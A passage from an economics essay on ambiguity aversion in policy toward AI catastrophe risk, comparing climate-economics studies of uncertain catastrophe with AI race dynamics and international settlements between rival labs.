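In four of the six cases, attitude to ambiguity makes no difference because the acceptable risk lies outside the range. In the other two, only a planner close to maxmin refuses. The choice depends more on whether AI would extend lives and how much people value additional consumption than on α. In Jones's model, extinction has a utility of zero regardless of how many people might otherwise have lived later, so a planner who cared about very distant generations could reach different conclusions.

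### What climate economists found

Economists have applied ambiguity rules to climate policy. Climate change resembles AI risk in some ways: scientists disagree about the chance of catastrophe, nobody can run repeated trials, and caution means giving up some benefits. Three studies used models in which a single planner weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

Antony Millner, Simon Dietz and Geoffrey Heal put the smooth model into DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy* (2013). The value of cutting emissions rose with ambiguity aversion, and in some plausible cases the increase was very large. In *Ambiguous Tipping Points* (2016), Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger studied a planner who doesn't know how likely warming is to push the climate past a threshold. Ambiguity aversion raised the optimal carbon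 tax only slightly. In *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (2017), Loïc Berger, Johannes Emmerling and Massimo Tavoni used experts' estimates of climate catastrophe and found that disagreement between models justified deeper emissions cuts.

The results differ partly because Millner and colleagues valued emission cuts that were fixed in advance, while Lemoine and Traeger calculated the best tax. A policy can become much more valuable even if its best level changes little. For example, a family might value its fire insurance far more after reading about fires but still have no reason to insure the house for more than it is worth.

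The severity of damage also affects how much ambiguity matters, even if scientists disagree equally about how much the planet will warm. In the smooth model with θ at 6.1, if two equally weighted climate models give expected utilities 0.02 apart, ambiguity lowers the value of doing nothing by 0.0003. If damages climb so steeply at high temperatures that the gap is 0.4, ambiguity lowers that value by 0.1, more than 300 times as much.

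Berger and colleagues identified another cause, which they considered the main one: how disagreement changes as emissions fall. Suppose doing nothing carries a 10% to 50% chance of a catastrophe that lowers utility from 1 to 0. Each of two policies lowers utility by 0.12 and moves the midpoint of the range from 30% to 20%. One narrows the range to between 10% and 30%, and the other shifts it to between 0% and 40%. Under expected utility, doing nothing is better than either policy, since 0.70 is more than 0.68. Under alpha-maxmin, the policy that narrows the range is better than doing nothing if α is above 0.6. The other policy is never better, however pessimistic the planner is, because it leaves the range as wide as before.

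The same reasoning applies to AI. In Gan's two calibrations, the risk is 25% or 75% under racing and 3.8% or 5.8% under a common rule. A settlement that everyone obeyed would therefore lower the average risk and narrow the gap between the two estimates. Ambiguity aversion favors settling most when a settlement does both.

The size of the climate effects does not carry over to AI races, because a planner who controls the world's emissions knows that each cut will reduce warming, while a lab that slows down knows only that its rivals may slow down a little. The climate planner also has no prize to lose. Real governments do worry that others will pollute while they pay for cuts, but the three studies omit this problem.

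Unlike the climate, a rival can also exploit a planner's caution or hide how close it is to finishing. Inspections could therefore change the rival's behaviour as well as the government's estimate of it, whereas better climate science cannot change how the climate behaves.
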